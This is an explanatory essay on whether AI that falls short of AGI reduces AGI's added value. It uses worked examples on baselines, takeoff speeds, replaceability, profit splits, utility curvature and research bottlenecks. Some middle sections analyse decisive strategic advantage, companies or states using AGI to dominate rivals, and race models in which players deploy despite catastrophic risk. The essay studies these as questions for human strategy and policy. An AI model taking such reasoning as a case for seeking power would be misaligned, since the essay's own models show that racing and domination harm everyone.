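# Do Incremental AI Gains Reduce the Value of a Jump to AGI?

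## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do essentially all human intellectual work at least as well as people can. Companies trying to build AGI release less capable systems along the way, and people use them. Some forecasters and policy writers conclude that AGI itself will add less than its reputation suggests, because these systems will already have delivered part of the benefit. Others reply that most of the benefit will come only with AGI, or that the weaker systems will not be in use long enough to matter.

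The argument assumes that a world with AGI would be better than today's by some amount. AI that falls short of AGI will come earlier and bring part of that improvement, leaving AGI to add only the rest when it arrives. So the more useful the weaker systems turn out to be, the less AGI adds.

Few people would dispute that incremental AI gains reduce the value of a jump to AGI, but they disagree about how much. If weaker systems bring nine tenths of the improvement expected from AGI, the argument is a serious reason not to hurry. It is still correct if they bring only a twentieth, but it should then change almost nobody's plans.

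*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gave an early version of the argument. Drexler argued that people value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and that no single service needs every ability at once. Expanding the range of services does require a way to develop new ones, which he expected automated AI research to provide. Once it did, he argued, AGI agents would have "relatively low marginal instrumental value". By "AGI agents" he meant unitary systems that modify themselves, and he compared them with a pool of services that could collectively do everything, up to a superhuman level. On the definition above, that pool would itself be AGI. His claim is therefore about the form AGI takes, and it does not settle how much value arrives before any AI covers the whole range of intellectual work.

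Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* presents a policy version of the argument. It recommends closing the "gates" to uncontrollable AGI and to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) while building many other forms of AI, with the stated aim of getting "all of the benefits without the risks". Taken literally, "all" implies that AGI would add no further benefit.

An older dispute about the speed of AI progress underlies these claims. Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, traces it to a 2008 debate in which Robin Hanson expected an AI revolution as gradual as the agricultural or industrial one, and Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a transition lasting between a few hours and a few years. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued for the gradualist side. He expects that before anyone builds AGI, someone will build a slightly worse version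 that already transforms the world, which Yudkowsky denies.

### AGI, transformative AI and what lies in between

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI in circulation. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to handle only "most economically valuable work", while a stricter definition requires it to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. An intermediate system is any AI more capable than today's that falls short of AGI. An AI that can do most paid intellectual work, but not all of it, is therefore an AGI by the charter and an intermediate system by the stricter definition used above. The choice of definition determines whether its benefits are counted as benefits of AGI or of intermediate systems.

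Transformative AI is AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky proposed the idea in 2016, and forecasters often take it to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. A collection of intermediate systems could be transformative without any AGI existing, and an AGI could remain in a laboratory for a while before it had any such effect.

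Davidson's (2023) *Takeoff speeds report* places intermediate systems on a scale according to the percentage of cognitive tasks that AI can readily perform, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that an organisation could fit the AI into its work within a year and would profit from doing so. Cognitive tasks include the thinking parts of manual jobs, such as a plumber working out what is wrong with a pipe. AGI is at about 100 per cent on this scale. Open Philanthropy, which published the report, summarises its question as how long AI takes to go from automating 20 per cent of tasks to automating all of them.

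AI at 50 per cent on the same scale would not necessarily deliver half the benefit of AGI. Wages in 2020 are a poor measure of the good that automation does, and a few tasks that AI cannot yet do may limit the output of all the rest.

### Dividing a total

The arithmetic under the argument is an identity:

*total value from today to AGI = value added by intermediate systems + remaining value*

Remaining value is the value of the world with AGI minus the value of the baseline, which is the world without AGI against which one measures AGI's benefit. Suppose, purely for illustration, that living standards are 1 today, 5 with intermediate AI and 100 with AGI. The total gain is 99. Intermediate AI supplies 4 of it and AGI the other 95. With the end points fixed, a more useful intermediate AI changes only the split:

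| Living standards with intermediate AI | Added by intermediate AI | Remaining value | Intermediate share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4 | 95 | 4% |
| 50 | 49 | 50 | 49% |
| 90 | 89 | 10 | 90% |

The total is 99 in every row, so somebody who cares only about where the world ends up has no reason to prefer one row to another. The differences between the rows do matter to somebody deciding whether to take the last step.

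Intermediate systems change the total gain only if they change the end point, the date AGI arrives, or the accompanying risk. For example, if years of living with intermediate AI leave behind institutions that can make better use of AGI, living standards might reach 110 instead of 100. The total gain would then be 109, and AGI's part of it would rise from 95 to 105. Intermediate AI would have increased what AGI adds, contrary to the argument's conclusion. The step "AGI can add only what is still missing" is therefore reliable only if the end point stays fixed.

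The date AGI arrives can matter even more. Davidson points out that, for a given difficulty of training AGI, a faster takeoff means a longer wait for AGI, because the earlier systems do less to speed up AI development. In the example, ten years at a living standard of 5 instead of 1 are worth 40 units (ten times 4). If useful intermediate systems also bring AGI forward by a single year, people spend that year at 100 instead of 5, which is worth 95 units.

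Suppose AGI carries a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that takes living standards to 0. The expected value of the world with AGI is then 90. If experience with intermediate systems halves the danger, the expected value rises to 95, and this gain of 5 is larger than the direct gain of 4. Intermediate systems may reduce the danger because, as Davidson argues, systems that resemble dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous are particularly useful for safety research. They could also increase it. Drexler warns that advanced AI services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build.

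### Sudden, quick and gradual

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level, or from modest economic effect, to far beyond that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term familiar, classified takeoffs by how long they last. The research group AI Impacts summarizes his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years), and fast (minutes to days).

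Christiano and many later writers use the same adjectives differently. They call a takeoff slow, or more clearly gradual, if intermediate systems transform the world before AGI arrives, and fast if AGI arrives in a world that earlier AI has changed little. The mismatch has caused a lot of confusion. Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, complains that readers take "slow" to mean there will be more time. Raemon weakly expects the opposite, because developers in a gradual takeoff would use AI to build better AI from early on, and progress would compound.

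A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend. Its size is the number of years that progress at the old rate would have taken to produce the same gain. If some measure of ability has been rising by 10 per cent a year and a new system raises it by about 160 per cent overnight, that is a ten-year discontinuity. The measure may then go back to rising by 10 per cent a year. Growth can also be fast without a discontinuity, as when a measure doubles every month for a year and finishes about 4,000 times higher. Alexander, in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which you still wouldn't want to ski down.

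Both properties affect the value of AGI. If the jump is sudden, there may never be a system close to AGI that delivers the benefits early. A smooth but quick rise produces many such systems, but each has perhaps a few months to be useful before a better one replaces it.

Christiano counts a takeoff as gradual if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year doubling. This test doesn't require judging how intelligent a system is. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins, because otherwise any economy that doubled in one year would pass, having also doubled over the four years that contain it. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year. By Alexander's figure, world output now takes around 25 years to double, so even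 the "slow" scenario is far faster than growth today.

History offers few cases of the other kind. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled over some period without having earlier doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, though output estimates for such early times are necessarily rough. In the data Davidson uses, no doubling since 1100 was more than three times as fast as the one before.

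A takeoff can be gradual by this yardstick and still leave most of the gains to AGI. If living standards in the example move with world output and double from 1 to 2 over four years of intermediate AI, the takeoff meets the yardstick. If AGI then raises them to 100, intermediate systems have supplied 1 of the 99 units gained. A forecaster can therefore agree with Christiano about the order of events and still hold that nearly all the value comes from the last step.

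### Capability takeoff and economic takeoff

Bostrom's definition concerns what AI systems can do, while Christiano's concerns what happens to the economy. Davidson calls these "capabilities takeoff" and "impact takeoff", and thinks impact takeoff is probably more important and certainly harder to forecast. A fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can be faster than the other. If regulation, safety concerns and other obstacles keep advanced AI out of the economy and give way only over decades, a fast capabilities takeoff leads to a slow impact takeoff. If organisations adopt more advanced systems with less delay than earlier ones, the economic effects can arrive closer together than the capabilities did.

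The need for physical equipment is another source of delay. In the growth model behind Davidson's estimates, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold while technology and the stock of machines and buildings stay the same, because cognitive labour can't replace physical inputs, such as those needed to build a house.

Sarma and colleagues divide the path into three stages: a capability exists, organisations deploy it, and society measurably changes. Productivity did not rise across American manufacturing until two to four decades after the sector adopted electricity. Software spreads much faster than wiring, so AI need not have the same lag. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different stages.

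The argument about AGI's value involves both sides of this division, because AGI's arrival is a change in capability, while the benefits on both sides of the identity come from use. Suppose an intermediate system could raise living standards from 1 to 5, but has raised them only to 1.5 by the time AGI appears because most firms are still working out what to do with it. It has then supplied half a unit of benefit. Anyone choosing a baseline faces the problem of how to treat the other 3.5 units, which would have come even without AGI.

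Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress, thinks this division now underlies much of the disagreement about AI risk. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she suspects that many of the less worried expect AGI soon but expect it to transform the real world very slowly. She proposes comparing views by how much progress physical technology would make if AI automated all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. The measure is the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that those fields would make in each calendar year. Believers in a fast takeoff expect centuries of progress within months or less, once AI has finished improving itself. Sceptics expect research to go modestly faster, or merely to avoid slowing down. On their view, the 100 in the example is far too high, and AGI offers no large gain for intermediate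 systems to reduce.

### From the identity to a number

The example yields 95 only because it assumes answers to all the disputed questions. It assumes that living standards are the thing to count. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects that an objective expressed only as consumption leaves out much of what would make life after AGI good, and adds that forecasts of output after AGI depend radically on their assumptions. The example also assumes that each unit counts equally. For a person who cares about proportional gains, the rise from 1 to 5 is about a third of the way to 100, rather than 4 per cent of the way.

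The 5 is a guess about how close the best intermediate systems come to doing what AGI does. The argument also has to specify how long a living standard of 5 lasts, because six months of it would matter little compared with thirty years, which is most of a working life.

The value AGI adds also depends on which world without AGI it is compared with. That world might look like today's, at 1. It might stop at 5, the level intermediate AI has reached when AGI becomes possible. Or intermediate systems might keep improving without ever becoming AGI and raise it to 40. If the world with AGI is at 100, AGI adds 99, 95 or 60 respectively, so three people could give those three answers while agreeing on every fact about AI.

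## Choosing the baseline and whose gain is counted

Suppose a company is about to finish an AGI. Living standards were 1 when the company started work, and intermediate AI has since raised them to 5. On launch day they jump to 100 and stay there. A rival will finish an equally good AGI one year later. We can measure the value of the company's AGI by adding up the yearly gains over the twenty years after launch, counting every year equally.

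| The world without the company's AGI | Living standards in that world | Gain over twenty years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Today's world, unchanged | 1 | 1,980 |
| AI stops at today's models | 2 | 1,960 |
| The best intermediate systems, but no AGI | 5 | 1,900 |
| The rival builds AGI a year later | 5 for one year, then 100 | 95 |

The system is the same in every row, and so is everything it does.

Today's world is the right baseline for measuring how different life with AGI would be from life now. It is a poor guide to any decision, because nobody can choose to keep the world as it is. Even if all AI development stopped tonight, people would keep finding uses for existing models, so the second row puts living standards at 2. That row suits a debate about halting AI development altogether, but the gain of 1,960 it attributes to AGI includes some gains that intermediate systems would have supplied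 without it.

The third row applies to a government that would allow everything short of AGI, as the proposals to stop at narrower AI tools recommend. This is also the baseline on which the usefulness of intermediate AI reduces what AGI adds. The baseline changes over time, so a single number can misstate it. If intermediate systems would have kept improving and raised living standards steadily from 5 to 40 over the twenty years, the average without AGI would be 22.5, and AGI would add 1,550. The baseline also includes benefits that existing systems could deliver but have not yet, each counted from the year it would have arrived. If slow adoption has held living standards to 1.5 on launch day, the baseline starts at 1.5 and rises from there.

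The fourth row is for people deciding about one project, such as its managers, its investors, or an engineer considering joining. The company changes only the first year, which people spend at 100 instead of 5.

### When someone else would have done it

Replaceability is the extent to which somebody else would do something if a given person or company did not. In the example, it removes 95 per cent of the company's contribution. The real figure depends on how far behind the rival is, how likely it is to succeed, and whether its AGI would be as good.

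The company contributes about 8 if its rival is one month behind and 475 if the rival is five years behind. An unlikely case can account for most of the expected contribution. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the rival finishes a year later and a 20 per cent chance that nobody else succeeds within the twenty years, the expected contribution is 456, of which 380 comes from the second case. The contribution also depends on the quality of the rival's AGI. If that AGI would arrive a year later and raise living standards only to 80, perhaps because its owners would govern badly, the company adds 95 in the first year and 20 in each of the other nineteen, or 475 in all.

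Beliefs about rivals can be badly wrong. Leo Szilard, who opposed nuclear weapons for decades after the war, pressed for an American atomic bomb because he thought Germany was ahead, but Germany turned out to be nowhere near a bomb. Also, not everyone is replaceable. Ord's (2022) study of the atomic bomb's development devotes a section to the profound impact that individuals had on it.

Replaceability also applies to only one builder at a time. Either company's withdrawal alone would reduce the world's gain by 95 or less, but if both agree to stop and nobody takes their place, the world forgoes 1,900. The smaller figure is therefore the wrong one for judging a treaty or a general ban.

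### The world, the builder and the rival

So far the gain has been humanity's. The company's owners will also care about profit. Suppose that whoever launches first keeps the whole market for the twenty years and takes 10 of each year's 100 as profit. Measured against the fourth baseline, in which the rival launches a year later, the gains divide like this:

| | If the company launches first | If only the rival launches, a year later | Difference |
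| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company's profit | 200 | 0 | +200 |
| Rival's profit | 0 | 190 | −190 |
| Everyone else | 1,800 | 1,715 | +85 |
| World | 2,000 | 1,905 | +95 |

The company gains 200, more than twice the world's gain of 95, because most of its profit is money the rival would otherwise have made. A third measure is the company's position relative to its rival, which goes from 190 behind to 200 ahead, a swing of 390. The same launch, measured against the same baseline, is therefore worth 95, 200 or 390 depending on whose gain one counts. This means an investor can be right to pay a lot for speed that does the public little good.

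The private figure depends heavily on competition. If the rival enters after a year and the two companies undercut each other until neither earns any more profit, the first company's profit falls from 200 to 10. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies this to trade between countries. An American company with the only AGI could sell its advice to German factories at monopoly prices and keep most of the gain. If several AI companies competed for the business, the factory owners might keep most of the gain instead. A commenter on the piece doubts that they would, expecting few sellers, whose AI systems would be clever enough to coordinate on prices. The commenter compares this with Europe's expansion after 1500, when the rest of the world supplied the labour and raw materials but did not receive most of the proceeds.

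"Everyone else" is also a crude category. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, output per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Industrial technology eventually reached Mali, but the gap it opened still hasn't closed after two centuries. A world average of 100 could hide a similar gap, so the value of AGI to a person in a poor country depends on when it would reach them.

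### How large a lead wins outright

Governments often value AGI for the power it would give them over other governments. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. *The Free World Must Prevail*, in Situational Awareness, treats superintelligence above all as a decisive economic and military advantage and argues that the survival of the free world depends on who gets it. On that view, the fourth baseline is a catastrophe, and a one-year lead justifies almost any sacrifice. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that this reasoning first has to assume that an AI able to give a present-day superpower such an advantage is possible.

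The nearest precedent is the United States, which had the only atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949 and didn't conquer anybody. Whether it could have is disputed. In an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter led by Katja Grace (2014, *Superintelligence 7*), one reader argued that it could have, by bombing Soviet cities while replenishing its small stock of bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and would have survived losing a few cities. Grace added that even if the country could have dominated the world this way, a small group inside the bomb project would have found it hard.

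Christiano's main point in the same discussion was this difference in size between a project and a country. A team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times as productive would still account for only a modest fraction of world output. At 1,000 times, it would be smaller than the world's armed forces, which could confiscate what it owned. He allowed one exception for a sudden, unexpected rise in the importance of AI research, which might take a company from 0.01 per cent of the world's resources to 90 per cent.

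Christiano thinks that a 12-month lead might still be decisive in a gradual takeoff, but that gaining it would be about as hard as getting airplanes 30 years before anyone else. When everyone is moving thirty times as fast, a year contains thirty years' worth of progress.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted the first half of that and disputed the second. He started from a slogan he had heard from Christiano, that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of between 3 years and about 4 months should be enough in a world moving 10 to 100 times as fast.

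Leads of that length are common in technology. Kokotajlo answered the usual objection, that no project can innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, by arguing that the leader doesn't need to. It can use everything others publish as well as its own secret discoveries, so it stays ahead as long as it has more of these secrets than any rival. Britain failed to keep its industrial inventions at home because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled them out over decades, but an AI company would have to keep its secrets for only a few years. He saw no reason why leaks, or the pressure to sell products, should speed up as much as research does. He also expected coalitions to find it harder to share AI research than to organise an embargo. He thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage, even in Christiano's kind of future.

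In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), published a little over a year later, he withdrew the central step. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its nearest competitor lacks, and the competitor acquires 100 a year, so the lead is one year. If everyone's research then speeds up tenfold, the competitor acquires 1,000 a year, and the same 100 ideas give the leader a lead of only about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 such ideas.

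Whether a company can keep its lead through a gradual takeoff depends on where its progress comes from. Kokotajlo compares two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If each accelerates under its own power, the distance between them grows but the time gap stays at three seconds. If nine tenths of the acceleration comes from a wind blowing on both, the distance grows a little and the time gap shrinks dramatically. A company that gets most of its ideas from public research is like a car in the second case. Kokotajlo concludes that, for such a company, keeping a 3-year lead through a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been during the twentieth century. This is very similar to Christiano's remark about airplanes.

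The review doesn't settle the matter, partly because it is unclear which kind of lead wins wars. A reader suggested that dominance might depend on the number of ideas rather than on time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and said a better model would probably work that way. If so, a lead that shrinks in months but grows in ideas could still become decisive. He also thought that one company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. He and Christiano disagreed less than they had supposed. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, and doubted only that a smaller body such as a company could. Kokotajlo had imagined the company capturing its own government, by lobbying or worse, rather than fighting it.

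Forethought considers whether a country could get there by growth alone. After AGI, output can buy more AI and robots, which produce more output, so growth speeds up and the largest economy extends its lead. But the other countries can trade with each other and grow as one bloc, so the leader needs to start with more than half of world output. That is a large share, but Britain's rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States from about 25 per cent to about 70. Copying is the more serious obstacle, because most factories and workers are outside any one country and AI companies will want to sell to them. A government would have to block those sales, at great cost to its own economy.

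According to the same article, a single company would have worse odds. It might have to grow $1 trillion of machinery to more than the roughly $400 trillion the rest of the world owns before anyone matched its AI. If it had nine months, its machinery would have to double every month. Forethought expects a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, but according to a later note, the scenario is more plausible than that suggests because AI software may improve much further before rivals catch up.

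Even a much larger economy may not let a country dominate others. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made this objection in the discussion under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. The American economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can't dominate either country because both can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Davidson, who wrote the article, accepted that he had overlooked this. He replied that outgrowing the rest of the world would also give a country a technological lead, which it could at some point use to destroy the other side's ability to strike back. Until then, a country could produce nearly all the world's output and still lack a decisive strategic advantage.

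### Why rivals race for a prize that is not worth having

A government that believes in a decisive advantage may hurry even when it expects AGI to do more harm than good. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives this from a model with two players. The first to deploy AGI (the leader) pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system works as intended and yields a prize *V*, of which the other player (the follower) gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each player *D*. The expected payoffs are:

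*Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I*

*Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D*

Tan assumes that *S* is close to zero, on the grounds that the first AGI would dominate every field, military and economic. A global catastrophe would harm the follower as much as the leader, so the disaster term is the same in both lines and drops out when a player compares them. Leading is better than following whenever *V* exceeds *I / ((1 − 2S)π)*, however bad the disaster would be.

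In an invented example, the prize is 100, the cost is 9, and there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that would cause each player a loss of 1,000. The follower gains nothing. The leader's expected payoff is then −19 and the follower's is −100. Both would be better off at 0, with no AGI, but a player who is sure the other is about to deploy will deploy first. Doubling the loss to 2,000 changes the payoffs to −119 and −200, but the advantage of leading is still 81. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes for which players race even though both would be better off without AGI. The region widens as the disaster gets worse, because a bigger disaster raises the prize needed to justify deployment but not the prize needed to start a race. A planner who cared about both players would count both players' losses and, with the original numbers, wait for a prize of about 232.

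A player has even more reason to rush if it believes it would build AGI more safely than its rival. If it puts the chance of success at 90 per cent for itself and 80 per cent for its rival, going first appears to prevent an expected loss of 100, and the advantage of leading rises from 81 to 181. This extra incentive does grow with the size of the disaster, so the worse a disaster such a player fears, the more reason it has to rush.

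How far this applies to the real world depends on two assumptions. The first is that the winner takes everything. The doubts about decisive advantage count against this but may not matter much, because the loss from deploying is so small compared with the prize that, with the numbers above, leading remains the better choice until the follower's share reaches 45 per cent. The second assumption matters more. It is that one side will deploy, so the model compares deploying first only with watching the other side deploy. Tan defends this by saying that the model describes a race already under way. He contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. So the result holds for a government convinced that its rival will deploy regardless, but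 a government that thinks its rival might hold back has a reason to wait.

Any benefit that both sides receive either way drops out of the comparison, as the disaster does. Suppose intermediate AI raises living standards to 50 before AGI arrives, instead of 5. What humanity still stands to gain from AGI falls from 95 to 50. On Tan's assumptions, the race is as attractive as before, since the winner still takes the prize and the loser still gets almost nothing. To weaken the incentive to race, intermediate systems would have to leave the runner-up strong enough to keep a large share.

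### Common errors

A spokesman for the invented company might say that its AGI will make life a hundred times better and, when asked about the danger, that the rival would build it anyway. He is then measuring the benefit against today's world and the risk against a world with the rival's AGI. If the rival really would build it anyway, the company can claim only 95 units of benefit, not 1,980. Readers can catch this inconsistency by writing down the living standards and the risk in the world without the project each time a claim depends on them, and checking that they stay the same.

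The baseline can also change more subtly, as in a 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's statement that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact "sooner". He said the impact is sooner relative to the date when superintelligence becomes reachable. But people who expect a slow takeoff usually put that date further off, so the impact comes later relative to 2021. That date is a poor baseline for comparing theories of takeoff because it depends on which theory is right.

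Adding the parts together usually reveals double counting. If someone credits intermediate AI with the rise from 1 to 5 and AGI with the rise from 1 to 100, the credited gains add up to 103 units a year, but the total gain is only 99. Adding the company's profit of 200 to the world's gain of 95 is the same mistake, because the 95 already includes both the profit and the rival's loss. If two companies each claim the full 1,900, their claims add up to 3,800, about twice what the world will gain.

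The last error is to measure AGI's gain against today's world instead of the world it would arrive in. If living standards are at 5 on launch day, the error is small, giving a gain of 99 units a year instead of 95. If they are at 50, it nearly doubles the answer. The error distorts estimates of power even more, because an AGI that could overwhelm today's armies might face opponents whose own AI is only slightly worse, though whether it would is part of the disagreement. In that exchange, Yudkowsky mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until AGI abruptly ended everything. Today's world is close to the right baseline for someone who believes that, but they should defend the forecast before using it.

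## Turning capability into value

To arrive at the living standards of 5 and 100 in the example, a forecaster has to judge what AI systems with certain abilities would produce and what that output would be worth to the people who receive it. The value curve shows how much good, output or power AI yields at each level of capability. If the curve rises early and then flattens, intermediate systems bring most of the gain and AGI adds little. If it stays low until AI is close to AGI, most of the gain comes with AGI.

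There are good reasons to expect either shape. People who already have a lot usually gain less from having more, which flattens the upper part of the curve. But most work consists of tasks that depend on one another, so a few tasks that AI can't do may limit the value of everything it can do, which would flatten the lower part.

### What a better-off person gains from more

Economists convert consumption into well-being with a utility function. A very common one has constant relative risk aversion (CRRA):

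*u(c) = (c^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η)*, or *u(c) = ln c* when *η = 1*

Here *c* is a person's living standard. An extra unit of it is worth *c^(−η)*, where the curvature parameter *η* (eta) sets how quickly that worth falls as *c* rises. At η = 0 every unit counts the same. At η = 1 equal proportional gains count equally, so a rise from 1 to 2 is worth as much as a rise from 50 to 100. At η = 2 each doubling of living standards cuts the worth of an extra unit to a quarter. This utility function is said to have constant relative risk aversion because a person with it would stake the same percentage of their wealth on a given bet whether they were rich or poor.

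| Curvature | Value of going from 1 to 5 | Value of going from 5 to 100 | Intermediate share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| η = 0 (linear) | 4 | 95 | 4% |
| η = 1 (logarithmic) | 1.61 | 3.00 | 35% |
| η = 2 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 81% |

Intermediate systems therefore bring either 4% or 80% of the benefit, depending only on the choice of η. Economists commonly use both 1 and 2 for η.

Values of η above 1 also limit how much utility consumption can provide. With η = 2, no living standard can raise utility by more than 1 unit above today's level, and intermediate AI has already supplied 0.8 of that. An AGI that raised living standards to a million times today's level instead of 100 times would hardly change intermediate AI's 81 per cent share of the gain. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, but intermediate AI's share still falls slowly as the living standards AGI brings rise. If AGI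 raised them to 10,000 times today's level, intermediate AI would still have supplied 17 per cent of the gain.

The formula describes one person, but the 5 is an average across people. Suppose intermediate AI lifts half of all people to 9 and leaves the other half at 1. The average is still 5, but with η = 2 the intermediate share falls from 81 per cent to 45, because AGI then brings the other half their first large improvement. The argument that diminishing returns make AGI less valuable therefore depends on the earlier gains being widely spread.

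Some goods don't follow this pattern. Extra years of life are the clearest case, because a good year now doesn't make next year less worth having. Benefits that reach more people, rather than giving more to each, also add up in full, so curing two million patients does twice as much good as curing one million. Greater wealth also does little to reduce the value of goods it can't buy. If intermediate AI makes everyone five times richer but a cure for dementia has to wait for AGI, the extra wealth may even make the cure more valuable, since people with better lives have more to lose. Power over rivals is another exception, because it depends on being ahead of them.

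### How the remaining tasks limit research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, works out the opposite force for scientific research. A research project in his model consists of many tasks, such as designing an experiment, running it and analysing the results. People can do all of them and machines can do some. A laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money between people and machines so as to progress as fast as possible. If AI takes over more of the human tasks and machines also get better at what they do, research speeds up by this factor:

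*speed-up = [λ^(−b) · s · (1 − ρ(1 − γ)) / γ + ρ(1 − s)]^(−1/b)*, where *b = θ / (θ − 1)*

- *γ* (gamma) is the share of research tasks that machines do at the start.
- *ρ* (rho) is the fraction of the original human tasks that people still do afterwards, so ρ = 0.1 if AI takes over nine tenths of them.
- *λ* (lambda) is the number of times more productive machines become at the tasks they do.
- *s* is the share of the research budget that goes to machines at the start.
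- *θ* (theta) is the bottleneck parameter, which sets how strongly the tasks depend on one another.

The parameter θ determines how task outputs combine. At θ = 1 they combine as an ordinary average, so a huge improvement in one task can greatly raise the combined output. At θ = −1 they combine as a harmonic mean, which stays close to the smallest values. For example, if two tasks each have an output of 1, increasing one output to a million raises their harmonic mean from 1 to just under 2.

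Suppose θ is −1, machines take a third of the budget and half the tasks are already mechanised. Machines then become 10 times better and AI takes over half of the human tasks. With θ = −1, *b* is ½. The first term in the brackets is 0.316 × ⅓ × 1.5, or 0.158, and the second is 0.5 × ⅔, or 0.333. They add up to 0.491. Raising that to the power −2 gives a speed-up of 4.1. The same calculation for other cases gives this table:

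| Share of human tasks AI takes over | Machines no better | 10 times better | 100 times better | Infinitely better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| Half | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| Nine tenths | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | no limit |
| *Share of the gain from the last tenth* | *17%* | *39%* | *74%* | *all* |

With machines 10 times better, full automation raises the speed of research from 1 to 22.5, a gain of 21.5. Automating the last tenth of the human tasks accounts for 8.5 of that gain, or about 39 per cent, although those tasks are only a twentieth of all research tasks. Automating the first tenth raises the speed from 1.7 to just under 2, a gain about a thirtieth as large.

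The last tasks needn't be especially hard or important for this to happen. Any tenth of the tasks would be worth as much if it came last. The term *ρ(1 − s)* in the formula contains no λ, so better machines don't reduce the delay that the remaining human tasks cause. As machines improve, those tasks account for a larger share of the total delay.

Better intermediate AI can therefore make AGI worth more. If AI has taken over nine tenths of the human tasks, and machines go from 10 times better to 100 times better, research goes from 14 times its old speed to 59 times. The gain from automating the last tenth also rises, from 8.5 to 166 times the old speed. The end point, assumed to be fixed in the argument, rises from 22.5 to 225 times the old speed.

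The model also supports the other side. Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold, and concludes that this takes "substantial but not complete automation" of human research tasks. With the numbers above, AI has to take over slightly more than half of them. If it takes over fewer, even infinitely productive machines would not be enough. If machines do 60 per cent of the tasks, they have to be roughly 100 times better, and at 80 per cent, roughly 10 times. So intermediate systems could transform science while people still did a fifth of the research tasks they do now. Research would then have about 40 per cent of its possible gain in speed, and AGI could still more than double that speed.

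The gain from automating the last tenth may not come from AGI either. AGI can do all intellectual work, but a research task may consist of growing cells, waiting for patients to respond to a drug or building a telescope. If a tenth of the human tasks are physical and AGI can't do them without much better robots, research reaches only 14 times its old speed, even with AGI. In pure mathematics or software, where nearly every task is intellectual, AGI would bring the full 22.5-fold speedup. Jones draws the same contrast between fields and expects even superintelligence to speed up drug development or particle physics only modestly, if experiments remain a large share of the work.

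All of this depends on θ being well below zero. Jones cites his study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which found negative values in every field and a median of about −1. However, they compared teams made up of different people, not tasks done by people with tasks done by machines. His other evidence is more informal. A computer can do a matrix calculation in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, greatly improved one important step in drug design without speeding up the whole process very much.

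The split depends less on the exact value of θ than one might expect. With weaker bottlenecks (θ = −½) and machines 10 times better, 90 per cent automation gives a speed-up of 21 and full automation gives 34, so the last 10 per cent still supplies 38 per cent of the gain.

### Weak links in the whole economy

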